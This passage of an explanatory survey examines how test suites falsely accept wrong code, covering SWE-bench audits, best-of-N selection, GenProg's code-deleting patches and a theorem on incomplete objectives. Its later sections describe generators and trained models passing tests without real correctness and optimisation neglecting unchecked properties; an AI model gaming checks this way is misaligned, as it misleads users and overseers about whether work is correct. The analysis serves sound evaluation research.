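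When the models saw the faulty code, coverage correlated only weakly with detection, even between models. For example, one Java method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same letters, even when they were stored as different types. The faulty version returned "not equal" for "abc" and "abc" when their types differed, and a model that read it wrote a test requiring that result. The test falsely accepts the faulty program and falsely rejects the corrected one, but it still counts towards coverage.

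Mutation testing doesn't help when the original program is faulty, because it needs a test suite that passes on that program. Applying it would mean discarding the tests that expose the fault.

Human developers wrote the code that contained these faults, so the results concern models as testers. They don't show how well mutants imitate the mistakes models make in their own programs.

### Demands that leave no trace in the code

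Suppose the shop also always charges for delivery on orders from abroad, but the programmer forgot this rule, so the function has no line about the destination. The five tests still cover all of the code and detect all four mutants, even though none of the tests involves an order from abroad. Both scores are calculated from the code that exists, so a requirement that nobody implemented can't lower either one.

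Even if the program implements every requirement, code coverage and mutation scores give more weight to requirements that take more code. Suppose a tax calculation produces 200 mutants and a rule against negative orders produces two. A suite that detects all 200 tax mutants but includes no negative orders has a mutation score of 99%, although it tests only one of the two requirements. The suite might capture almost none of the task's difficulty for a generator that gets the tax right but usually omits the rule.

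A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If no test runs a line, the tests will miss any fault that affects only that line. A high score means the tests ran most of the code or detected most of the planted faults, but it doesn't measure what share of the task's demands they check. To find that share, someone has to list the demands and compare them with the tests' assertions.

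## How many wrong solutions do test suites in use accept?

Researchers audit a test suite by applying a stricter standard to solutions that passed it. They usually report the share of accepted solutions that are wrong (one minus precision), rather than *f*. An early example is HumanEval+, which in 2023 gave the HumanEval tasks about 80 times as many tests. *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP dropped by 15–20% under the stronger tests.

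More recent audits mostly study SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, gets the issue and the project's code and has to write a patch that resolves the issue. Each task also comes with the fix that the project's developers wrote and the tests they changed along with it. The agent's patch counts as correct if it passes those tests. The audits use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 developers, who removed tasks with unsuitable tests.

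### Tests that nobody ran

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix, although the projects have many others. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the test files on 877 passing patches from three agents. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the developers' fix passed. They repeated these tests 20 times to exclude any with random results, and ignored tests of coding style, such as one that bans spaces at the end of a line.

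Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) were wrong. The three agents made 1,500 attempts in total, so counting those 68 patches as failures lowers their scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One of the wrong patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an older format. It passed the tests that SWE-bench runs but failed another test that decodes data in that format.

This part of the gap takes little effort to close, because the tests already exist. Wang and colleagues recommend running all of them by default, except those that only check style.

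### Patches that behave differently from the fix

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that no developer test covers. It shows a language model the agent's patch and the developers' fix, and asks for tests that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A patch can behave differently from the fix and still do everything the issue requires, so Li and colleagues misread this figure when they cite it as the share of passing patches that are "behaviorally incorrect".

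Wang and colleagues checked 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every developer test.

One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, SymPy failed to create points with ordinary coordinates because a check for imaginary numbers was faulty. The developers fixed the check, but the agent's patch skipped it in that mode, so SymPy would accept imaginary coordinates too.

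In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure in a certain format. Both the patch and the fix stop the crash, but after the figure is loaded again, the object it is drawn on is available only with the fix. The issue doesn't specify whether the object should be available.

If the 77 patches are representative, about 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which makes the agents' scores 6.4 points too high. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Better tests alone can't narrow this range much, because someone first has to decide what the issues require.

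The estimate also leaves out any wrong patches that both the developers' tests and PatchDiff missed. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard that counts a patch as correct unless it has been proven wrong therefore reports the highest score the evidence allows.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a similar search, in which an adversarial auditor writes tests to distinguish each passing patch from the developers' fix. It reports that these tests overturn 26.8% of passing patches, but this figure is the difference between two pass rates, so it may be in percentage points instead. The search also counts every difference from the fix as an error, so its result is more comparable to the 29.6% from PatchDiff than to the 11.0% estimate.

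### Strengthened test suites

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write additional tests in two stages. In the first stage, GPT-5 writes tests based on the issue, the fix and the existing tests, and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the fix. A program then finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

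In the second stage, GPT-5 writes the mutants, which are meant to look like plausible wrong solutions. Three language models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the fix. If a mutant behaves differently but passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If it behaves the same but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

Yu and colleagues then tested 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, hence the claim that one in five "solved" patches is wrong. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

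In 251 of the 500 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. In one of these tasks, Django had to give a database password to another program, which only accepts text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other types to text.

The first draft of the new tests caused most of the effect, lowering scores by 10.3 points. Covering the missed lines lowered them by only 1.0 more point, and using the mutants lowered them by another 3.3. This fits the earlier finding that code coverage is a poor indicator of how well tests check the code they run.

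The number of wrong patches an audit finds depends heavily on its method. UTBoost, an earlier tool for adding tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Li and colleagues tested the top ten agents with their tool, STING, which rejected 329 patches, or 8.5% of the about 3,850 passing patches that the agents' published scores imply. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, one of the agents in both studies, lost 6.4 points under the tests from STING and 16.6 under those from SWE-ABS. Either STING misses many wrong patches or SWE-ABS rejects some correct ones, and both may be true.

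The rate seems to be lower for programming contests, at least on AtCoder. An audit of 20,375 accepted submissions to that contest site found that 589 (2.9%) were wrong.

### What is wrong with the rejected patches

In their conference slides, Yu and colleagues classify 100 of the patches that their new tests rejected. They attribute 46% to logic errors and 29% to incomplete fixes. Another 13% confuse types of data, such as numbers and text, and 12% mishandle boundary cases, such as empty inputs.

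One agent made a logic error when patching Django's administration pages, where a "save as new" button copies a record. The button used to appear for users with permission to change records, but the issue asked for it to depend on permission to add them. The agent's patch required both permissions, so it still hid the button from users who could only add and view records. An incomplete fix handles the main case but misses related ones. For example, a patch for SymPy let programmers subclass its permutation class, but some internal functions still returned objects of the original class.

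The exact percentages are uncertain. An earlier version of the paper gives 47% for logic errors and 35% for incomplete fixes. The two people who classified the patches had a Cohen's κ of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Neither version has a category for correct patches that the new tests wrongly rejected, so we can't estimate from this sample how common they are.

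### Tasks that accept a deliberately wrong variant

STING can look for weaknesses in a test suite without patches from agents. It makes variants of the developers' fix and runs the existing tests on them. Some variants come from 32 standard mutation operators, and GPT-5 mini writes the others, ten for each task.

In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered variant passed all the tests. At least one variant from GPT-5 mini passed in 380 tasks, while at least one from the standard operators passed in only 50. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-5 mini had the tests and instructions to write variants likely to pass them, but it suggests that a suite can catch nearly all simple mutants and still miss the kind of wrong solution a language model might write.

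A task counts toward the 77% if even one variant survives, whether or not any agent would make that mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents get wrong patches accepted. Some survivors may also be equivalent mutants, although Li and colleagues tried to filter these out.

For 211 tasks (42%), STING produced at least one new test that met all its requirements, including that the fix passes and a surviving variant fails. This is stronger evidence of a gap because the test shows that the two behave differently. The 42% could still be an undercount, since STING may have missed a suitable test for some tasks.

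To see why variants survived, Li and colleagues examined 77 of the affected tasks:

- In 43 tasks, the tests tried too few inputs.
- In 15, they missed a path through the code that the fix had changed.
- In 13, their assertions were too weak.
- In 6, they ignored the program's surroundings, such as a password that was already set on the computer.

So most of these suites are partial in the same way as the ten fixed lists in the sorting example, and only 13 have a weak oracle like the order check.

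### Do stronger tests reject correct patches?

The new tests are based on the developers' fix, so they may require details that the issue never mentions. In one task, pytest, a testing tool, crashed when displaying certain data. The developers' fix also limited the displayed text to 42 characters. One test that GPT-5 wrote for SWE-ABS required this limit, so it would have rejected a patch that stopped the crash but displayed more text.

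Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found tests like this in 53. They revised or removed these tests before calculating their main results. They report this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 10.6% is the share of tasks with such tests, not the share of correct patches that were rejected.

Excluding those 53 tasks, Yu and colleagues report 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the original 11,041. So about a tenth of the tasks account for 23% of the rejections, even after the corrections. Perhaps the original tests for these tasks were unusually weak, but some of the new tests may still be too specific.

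STING has several safeguards against this problem. Its tests may only use a program's public functions, and they must still pass when STING rewrites the fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables. A language model also looks for tests that depend on how the fix works. Li and colleagues say that this validation removed 23% of the candidate tests. But rewriting the fix wouldn't expose a test like the one for pytest, because every rewritten version would keep the 42-character limit, so only the language model could catch it.

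Li and colleagues checked 66 of the patches that STING rejected and concluded that all were invalid, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues couldn't decide about 51 of their 77 patches. STING may have filtered out most of the tests that depend on unspecified details, but the reviewers may also have trusted their own tests too readily.

Wang and colleagues guarded against the problem by treating a difference in behaviour only as a reason to inspect a patch. They also kept the undecided patches separate from the wrong ones. This seems the most careful approach, but it leaves a wide range of possible error rates.

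For the top agents of late 2025, the share of passing patches that are wrong is probably between the 8.5% that STING rejected and the 19.8% that SWE-ABS rejected. It could be higher if many faults escaped both. The original tests can also be too strict. An OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks found some whose tests required a particular implementation or something the issue didn't mention.

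### From wrong patches to the false accept rate

The SWE-ABS results also give a rough estimate of *f*. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, and 8,857 patches passed both the original and the strengthened tests. If only those were correct, the other 6,143 attempts were wrong. The original tests accepted 2,184 of these, so *f* was about 36%. Measured in bits, the original tests supplied about 58% of the information needed to find a correct patch.

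Yu and colleagues also report scores for models that used the same simple setup, in which they could only run commands. *f* and the share of accepted patches that are wrong can be calculated from these scores:

| Model | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Wrong among accepted | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 7.7% |
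| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |

As on HumanEval, the strongest of these models has both the highest precision and the highest *f*.

Some of the increase in *f* may come from over-specific new tests that reject correct patches. Such tests would affect the strongest model most, because it has the most correct patches. But they would have to account for most of the rejected Claude patches to bring Claude's *f* down to GPT-4o's. These figures also combine tasks of very different difficulty.

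### What maintainers would accept

A patch can work correctly and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes it accepts. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

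Reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is good, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

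But the 24-point gap includes more than functional faults. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue properly, broke other code, or had poor code quality. The first two are functional faults. A patch with poor code quality may still do everything the issue asks, so it is a false accept only if the task is to write code the project would accept.

The mix of reasons also differed between models. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only problem was code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in code quality.

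The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to the review, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so later models may do better.

The reviews also differed from normal ones because the issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR told the maintainers not to reject patches for lacking new tests, which made it easier for the agents' patches to pass. The gap varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

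For the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the issues. The sample was small and not random, but correcting for this error rate hardly changed the result.

METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when solutions only had to pass the tests and 8 minutes when maintainers judged them. The difference is fairly close to a direct measure of the difficulty the tests miss, although part of that difficulty is writing code of acceptable quality. The exact times are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

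### What the percentages refer to

Several of these figures look comparable but have different denominators. Points are percentage points of an agent's score.

| Study | Figure | Percentage of what? | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7.8% | 877 passing patches | Patches that fail other developer tests |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.5 points | 1,500 attempts | The same 68 patches |
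| Wang and colleagues | 29.6% | 877 passing patches | Patches that behave differently from the fix |
| Wang and colleagues | 28.6% | 77 patches that behave differently from the fix | Patches that are certainly wrong |
| Wang and colleagues | 11.0% | 877 passing patches | Estimated wrong patches, with undecided ones treated as correct |
| Yu and colleagues | 19.8% | 11,041 passing patches | Patches that fail the strengthened tests |
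| Yu and colleagues | 14.6 points | 15,000 attempts | The same 2,184 patches |
| Yu and colleagues | 10.6% | 500 tasks | Tasks with over-specific new tests before correction |
| Yu and colleagues | 46% and 29% | 100 rejected patches | Logic errors and incomplete fixes |
| Li and colleagues | 77% | 500 tasks | Tasks that accept at least one altered variant |
| Li and colleagues | 42% | 500 tasks | Tasks for which STING produced a validated new test |
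| Li and colleagues | 8.5% | About 3,850 passing patches | Patches that fail the new tests |
| METR | 68% | 47 human patches already accepted by the projects | Patches that maintainers approved again |
| METR | 24.2 points | Attempts at 95 tasks, with approval scaled to the 68% | Gap between test scores and maintainer approval |

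## What happens when candidates are tried until one passes?

The SWE-bench audits examined one submitted patch per agent and task. A generator can also produce many candidates for the same task and submit one that passes. In the simplest version, the checker stays fixed and earlier failures don't affect later candidates. Training against a checker is a separate problem because it changes the generator.

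### The success formula

Suppose a generator writes up to *N* candidates and the user submits the first one that passes. Let *a* = *tp* be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and let *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*) be the chance that the checker accepts it at all. The user submits a correct third candidate, for example, if the first two fail, which has probability (1 − *s*)², and the third is correct and passes, which has probability *a*. Adding up these chances for all *N* positions gives the probability of submitting a correct solution:

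*S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)*

Iyengar proves this formula for a user who draws all *N* candidates and then picks at random among those that pass. Stopping at the first candidate that passes gives the same chance of success, because a random pick is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first that passes. If no candidate passes, the user submits nothing, and the formula counts this as a failure.

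The factor 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N* is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The factor *a/s* is the precision, which doesn't depend on *N*. So the chance of success can't rise above the precision, however many candidates the generator writes.

With *p* = 1%, *t* = 1 and *f* = 5%, the numbers are:

| Candidates | At least one is correct | At least one passes | The submitted one is correct |
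|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 45.9% | 7.7% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 84.1% | 14.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 16.8% |

After 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is correct, but only a 16.8% chance that the submitted one is. About five wrong candidates pass for every correct one, and the checker can't distinguish between them. Trying another 900 candidates wouldn't raise the submitted candidate's chance of being correct, but cutting *f* from 5% to 0.5% would raise its maximum to 67%.

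With ten candidates, the success rate is 7.7%, fairly close to the 9.6% a perfect checker would allow. A trial this small can therefore make a checker look much better than it will be with thousands of candidates.

Stopping as soon as a candidate passes also makes sense, since further candidates can't improve the odds of success. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems. It saved 5–25% of the budget, depending on the budget's size, with about the same success rate.

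False rejects usually matter less when the generator can try again, but with a single attempt they can make a checker worse than none. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, a language model estimated the chance that each patch for SWE-bench Verified was correct, and a filter rejected patches that scored below 50%. With one patch per task, this filter lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

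The formula applies to one task at a time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the MATH set in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The formula also assumes the candidates for a task are independent, and Iyengar warns that it may mislead when many are near-duplicates.

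### Pass rates that keep rising

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made an optimistic case for generating many candidates. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which each fix changes only one file. The share of tasks with at least one passing patch rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time reached 43% with a single attempt.

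But a task counted as solved if any patch passed the tests, so these figures include false accepts. Even a fairly strict test suite can produce many false accepts with 250 attempts per task. Suppose a model can never solve a certain task, and one in 1,000 of its wrong patches passes. The chance that at least one of 250 passes is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or 22%. If one in 100 passes, the chance is 92%. We don't know how much of the rise from 15.9% to 56% came from false accepts.

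Tests with random results make this worse, because a patch that usually fails may pass by chance in one of many attempts. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of the tasks, but their results were similar when they excluded those tasks.

The gains are more convincing for formal proofs, where the checker never accepts an invalid proof. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of these tasks with many attempts than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did with one. For ordinary maths problems, Brown and colleagues had no automatic checker, so they used majority votes and reward models, which are trained to score answers. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of MATH problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best of these methods picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

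### Can a weak model catch up with a strong one?

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model with unlimited attempts could match a strong model with one. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to select programs and the extended tests to judge them. If the weak model's precision is below the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt, it can't match the strong model however many attempts it gets. The weak model in the earlier example has a precision of 88%, so it can't match a strong model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt.

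They found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Tasks with poor tests caused most of this effect. On HumanEval, the tests had a precision below 90% for 70 of the 150 tasks analyzed.

Iyengar found that *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with a model's accuracy. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, so his result is a separate finding.

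Stronger models' wrong answers pass the tests more often, at least on these benchmarks. Besides the HumanEval result, Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and *f* for ten models on MBPP, and the same ordering for three models on CodeContests. One likely reason is that weak models' mistakes often break the program on ordinary inputs, while strong models' mistakes tend to affect only unusual ones.

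A checker that gives scores can be adjusted for a stronger generator by changing the score needed to pass. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 19 reward models. With the same threshold for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine. A test suite that only passes or fails a program can't be adjusted this way.

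### When a wrong answer has a cost

A faulty program that someone trusts can do more harm than no program, which the discussion so far has not taken into account. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task from models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, then averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though generating an attempt carried no penalty.

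A limit like this wouldn't make sense if every task were equally hard. However many attempts the checker had rejected, the next would have the same chance of being right or wrong as the first, so it would be best either never to start or to continue until something passes. If accepting a wrong candidate does *C* times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, trying is worthwhile when precision, the share of passing candidates that are right, is above *C*/(1 + *C*). For *C* = 4, that threshold is 80%.

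The best limit on the number of tries is finite because each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a *p* = 87% chance that a candidate is correct, and 42% are hard, with *p* = 13%. The checker passes every correct candidate (*t* = 1) and 25% of wrong ones (*f* = 25%). Another try at an easy task is worthwhile as long as accepting a wrong candidate does no more than about 27 times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. For a hard task, the limit is 0.6 times.

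The user doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard. On the first attempt, a correct submission is about five times as likely as a wrong one. Most easy tasks pass on that attempt, so 83% of the remaining tasks are hard. On the second attempt, a correct submission is only 1.4 times as likely as a wrong one, and on the third it is less likely. By this calculation, the best limit is two attempts if a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one attempt if it does two or four times as much. If it does eight times as much, it is better not to try.

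The limit varies widely between models. The share of wrong submissions rises quickly with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama models, so more attempts are worthwhile for them, especially when costs are low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. They report that the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten.

### Patches that only delete code

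Researchers in automated program repair had run into the same problem years before. GenProg, the repair program whose fix for sorting was to return an empty list, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues checked its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found patches that passed the tests for only 18 defects and correct patches for two.

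GenProg uses the number of tests each candidate passes to guide its search, so it doesn't strictly sample at random. But for most of the defects, only one test failed at the start, so this number gave the search almost no guidance until a patch passed every test. RSRepair, a similar tool that searches at random, reportedly found patches faster.

The gap between 55 and 18 came from errors in how GenProg ran the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, not the image itself. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could break the script in a way that GenProg counted as success.

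Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed the tests, only five were correct, and 104 were equivalent to deleting some code or making a function stop early. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. In libtiff, for example, the patches removed a faulty check against oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

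Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting lines or blocks of code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, so it did at least as well as GenProg by both measures. Some of the researchers had built competing repair tools, so the team had an interest in the comparison, but they also wrote a test to expose the fault in each wrong GenProg patch that passed.

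They added these tests to the suites, corrected the test scripts and reran GenProg wherever it had produced a wrong patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none, probably because it could hardly ever write a correct patch for these defects. If *p* is zero, precision is also zero for any *f* above zero, and a better checker can only replace wrong answers with no answer, which still helps anyone who would have trusted the wrong patches.

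### More possible patches, fewer correct ones

One response is to let the generator write a wider range of patches. Long and Rinard (2016) tested this with their own repair tools, SPR and Prophet, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They left out 36 of the 105 GenProg defects because these were deliberate changes to the software rather than faults. For the other 69, they varied how many lines the tools could change and in what ways. Each search ran for up to 12 hours.

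Passing patches were far more common than correct ones. For PHP, Prophet's standard settings produced 285 passing patches, of which 18 were correct, or about 16 passing patches per correct one. For the other seven programs, they produced 2,564 passing patches, of which only seven were correct, or about 370 per correct one. Long and Rinard attribute this difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, compared with at most 773 for any of the others. But PHP is the only program in the study with such a large suite, and it may also differ from the others in other ways.

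The widest settings let Prophet consider 2,000 statements per defect instead of 200 and write more complex conditions and replacement values. This gave it more than 12 times as many patch templates to search. It also put correct patches within reach for five more defects, but Prophet found fewer of them:

| Outcome for Prophet | Standard settings | Widest settings |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch within reach | 19 | 24 |
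| First passing patch was correct | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

Some of the losses came from running out of time, which a faster computer could fix, but others came from wrong patches that passed before the correct one. For PHP, allowing more complex conditions while keeping the limit of 200 statements reduced the number of defects whose first passing patch was correct from ten to seven. Prophet didn't run out of time on any of these defects, and in the three lost cases a wrong patch passed first.

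By the success formula, a richer set of candidates helps only if it increases *a* by a larger factor than *s*. Here, the new settings mostly added wrong patches that passed.

Prophet does as well as it does because it uses information that isn't in the tests. It learns from past human patches which changes are likely to be correct, and tries those first. Long and Rinard calculated what would happen if a developer reviewed up to ten passing patches per defect. For the programs other than PHP, the developer would find correct patches for five defects using Prophet's order and about two using a random order. For PHP, which has stronger tests, the figures are 11 and about ten, so the order matters more when the tests are weak.

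### Why more checkers may not help

If two checkers make independent errors and each has an *f* of 5%, only 0.25% of wrong candidates pass both. With *p* = 1% and no false rejects, the ceiling on success rises from 16.8% to 80%. But some mistakes may get past every checker. If 2% of wrong candidates always pass, and each checker's other errors are independent, then 2.1% of wrong candidates pass both checkers and the ceiling is only 33%. Adding more similar checkers can't raise it above 34%.

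Running the same test suite twice is an extreme case, because the second run accepts exactly the same candidates unless the results are random. Language models that judge answers are less consistent, so repeating the question can change the verdict. Iyengar finds that a majority vote over several calls lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

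He gives an example in which a judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers three times out of four each, and the other 40% only one time in 20. A single call accepts 47% of the wrong answers on average. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 60% of the wrong answers in total. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the rest, voting doesn't change which correct answers are accepted. With *p* = 40%, voting therefore lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

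On the MATH-500 problems, taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of using one lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems and changed the measured success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers to these problems passed at least six of eight judges. The extra calls helped on the GPQA science questions, where they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 16 candidates per question, the success rate rose by 3.3 percentage points.

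Even on GPQA, more checking isn't always worth the money. If each judge call costs as much as writing a candidate, a user with a fixed budget has to choose between more candidates and more judge calls. Iyengar found that always using nine calls per candidate scored an average of 3.8 points below the best choice for each budget, while always using one call scored 2.6 points below it.

Combining different kinds of checkers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Weaver combines many weak checkers into a single score. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA, the same method was correct only about 43% of the time, while a single judge call achieved 46–49%. The highest accuracy a user can reach by always submitting the top-scoring answer depends on how often the very highest scores go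 to correct answers. A checker that is good on average can still often give those scores to wrong answers.

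## Why do errors move to the properties nobody checks?

When a generator only samples candidates, the checker has no influence on which mistakes the generator makes, but feedback from the checker gives it that influence. Neither a programmer paid for passing tests nor a language model trained on test results is rewarded for effort on properties the tests ignore. If that effort could improve the tested properties instead, it tends to shift to them.

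### Ten hours and two properties

Suppose a programmer has ten hours to improve a program that reads files. Users care about its speed and how it handles damaged files. Spending *x* hours on either property is worth √*x*, so the first hour helps more than the tenth. The programmer plans to spend one hour on speed and nine on damaged files, but then the employer starts paying only for speed.

| Hours on speed | Hours on damaged files | Value the employer measures | Value to users |
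|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Every hour moved to speed raises the programmer's pay, so the programmer earns the most by spending no time on damaged files. When the last hour is moved, the value of speed rises by only 0.16 and users lose 1.00, but the programmer's pay still rises. The programmer can make this choice without knowing that the measure is incomplete or intending any harm.

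The incentive helps users at first because the original plan neglected speed. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that speed was a good measure of the program's value.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a machine pursues an objective that mentions only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. They assume that:

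- the person's utility rises with every attribute, and the machine's objective rises with every attribute it mentions
- raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource
- each attribute has a lowest possible value
- the machine pushes its objective as high as it can go.

The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention ends up at its lowest value. The proof is that if such an attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise one the objective does mention. That would improve the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

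Under the second theorem, optimisation eventually takes the person's utility below any level they name, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction has to be either impossible or bad. Such cases typically involve diminishing returns of the kind in the table.

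In the ten-hour example, the neglected property can't fall below zero, so the loss is at most 3.16. In real software, a neglected property can fall much lower, as it did when GenProg patches reopened a security hole in libtiff.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and optimises only the first two. The total can rise to 20, when all four values are 5, but it falls to 14.1 if the other two end at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and each pair eventually made things worse than at the start.

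They also show two ways to avoid the loss. The first is to make the machine keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is to keep changing the objective so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This works if the machine moves slowly between changes and lowers unmentioned attributes only to gain something on the mentioned ones. If it might lower them for no gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

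### The same problem at work

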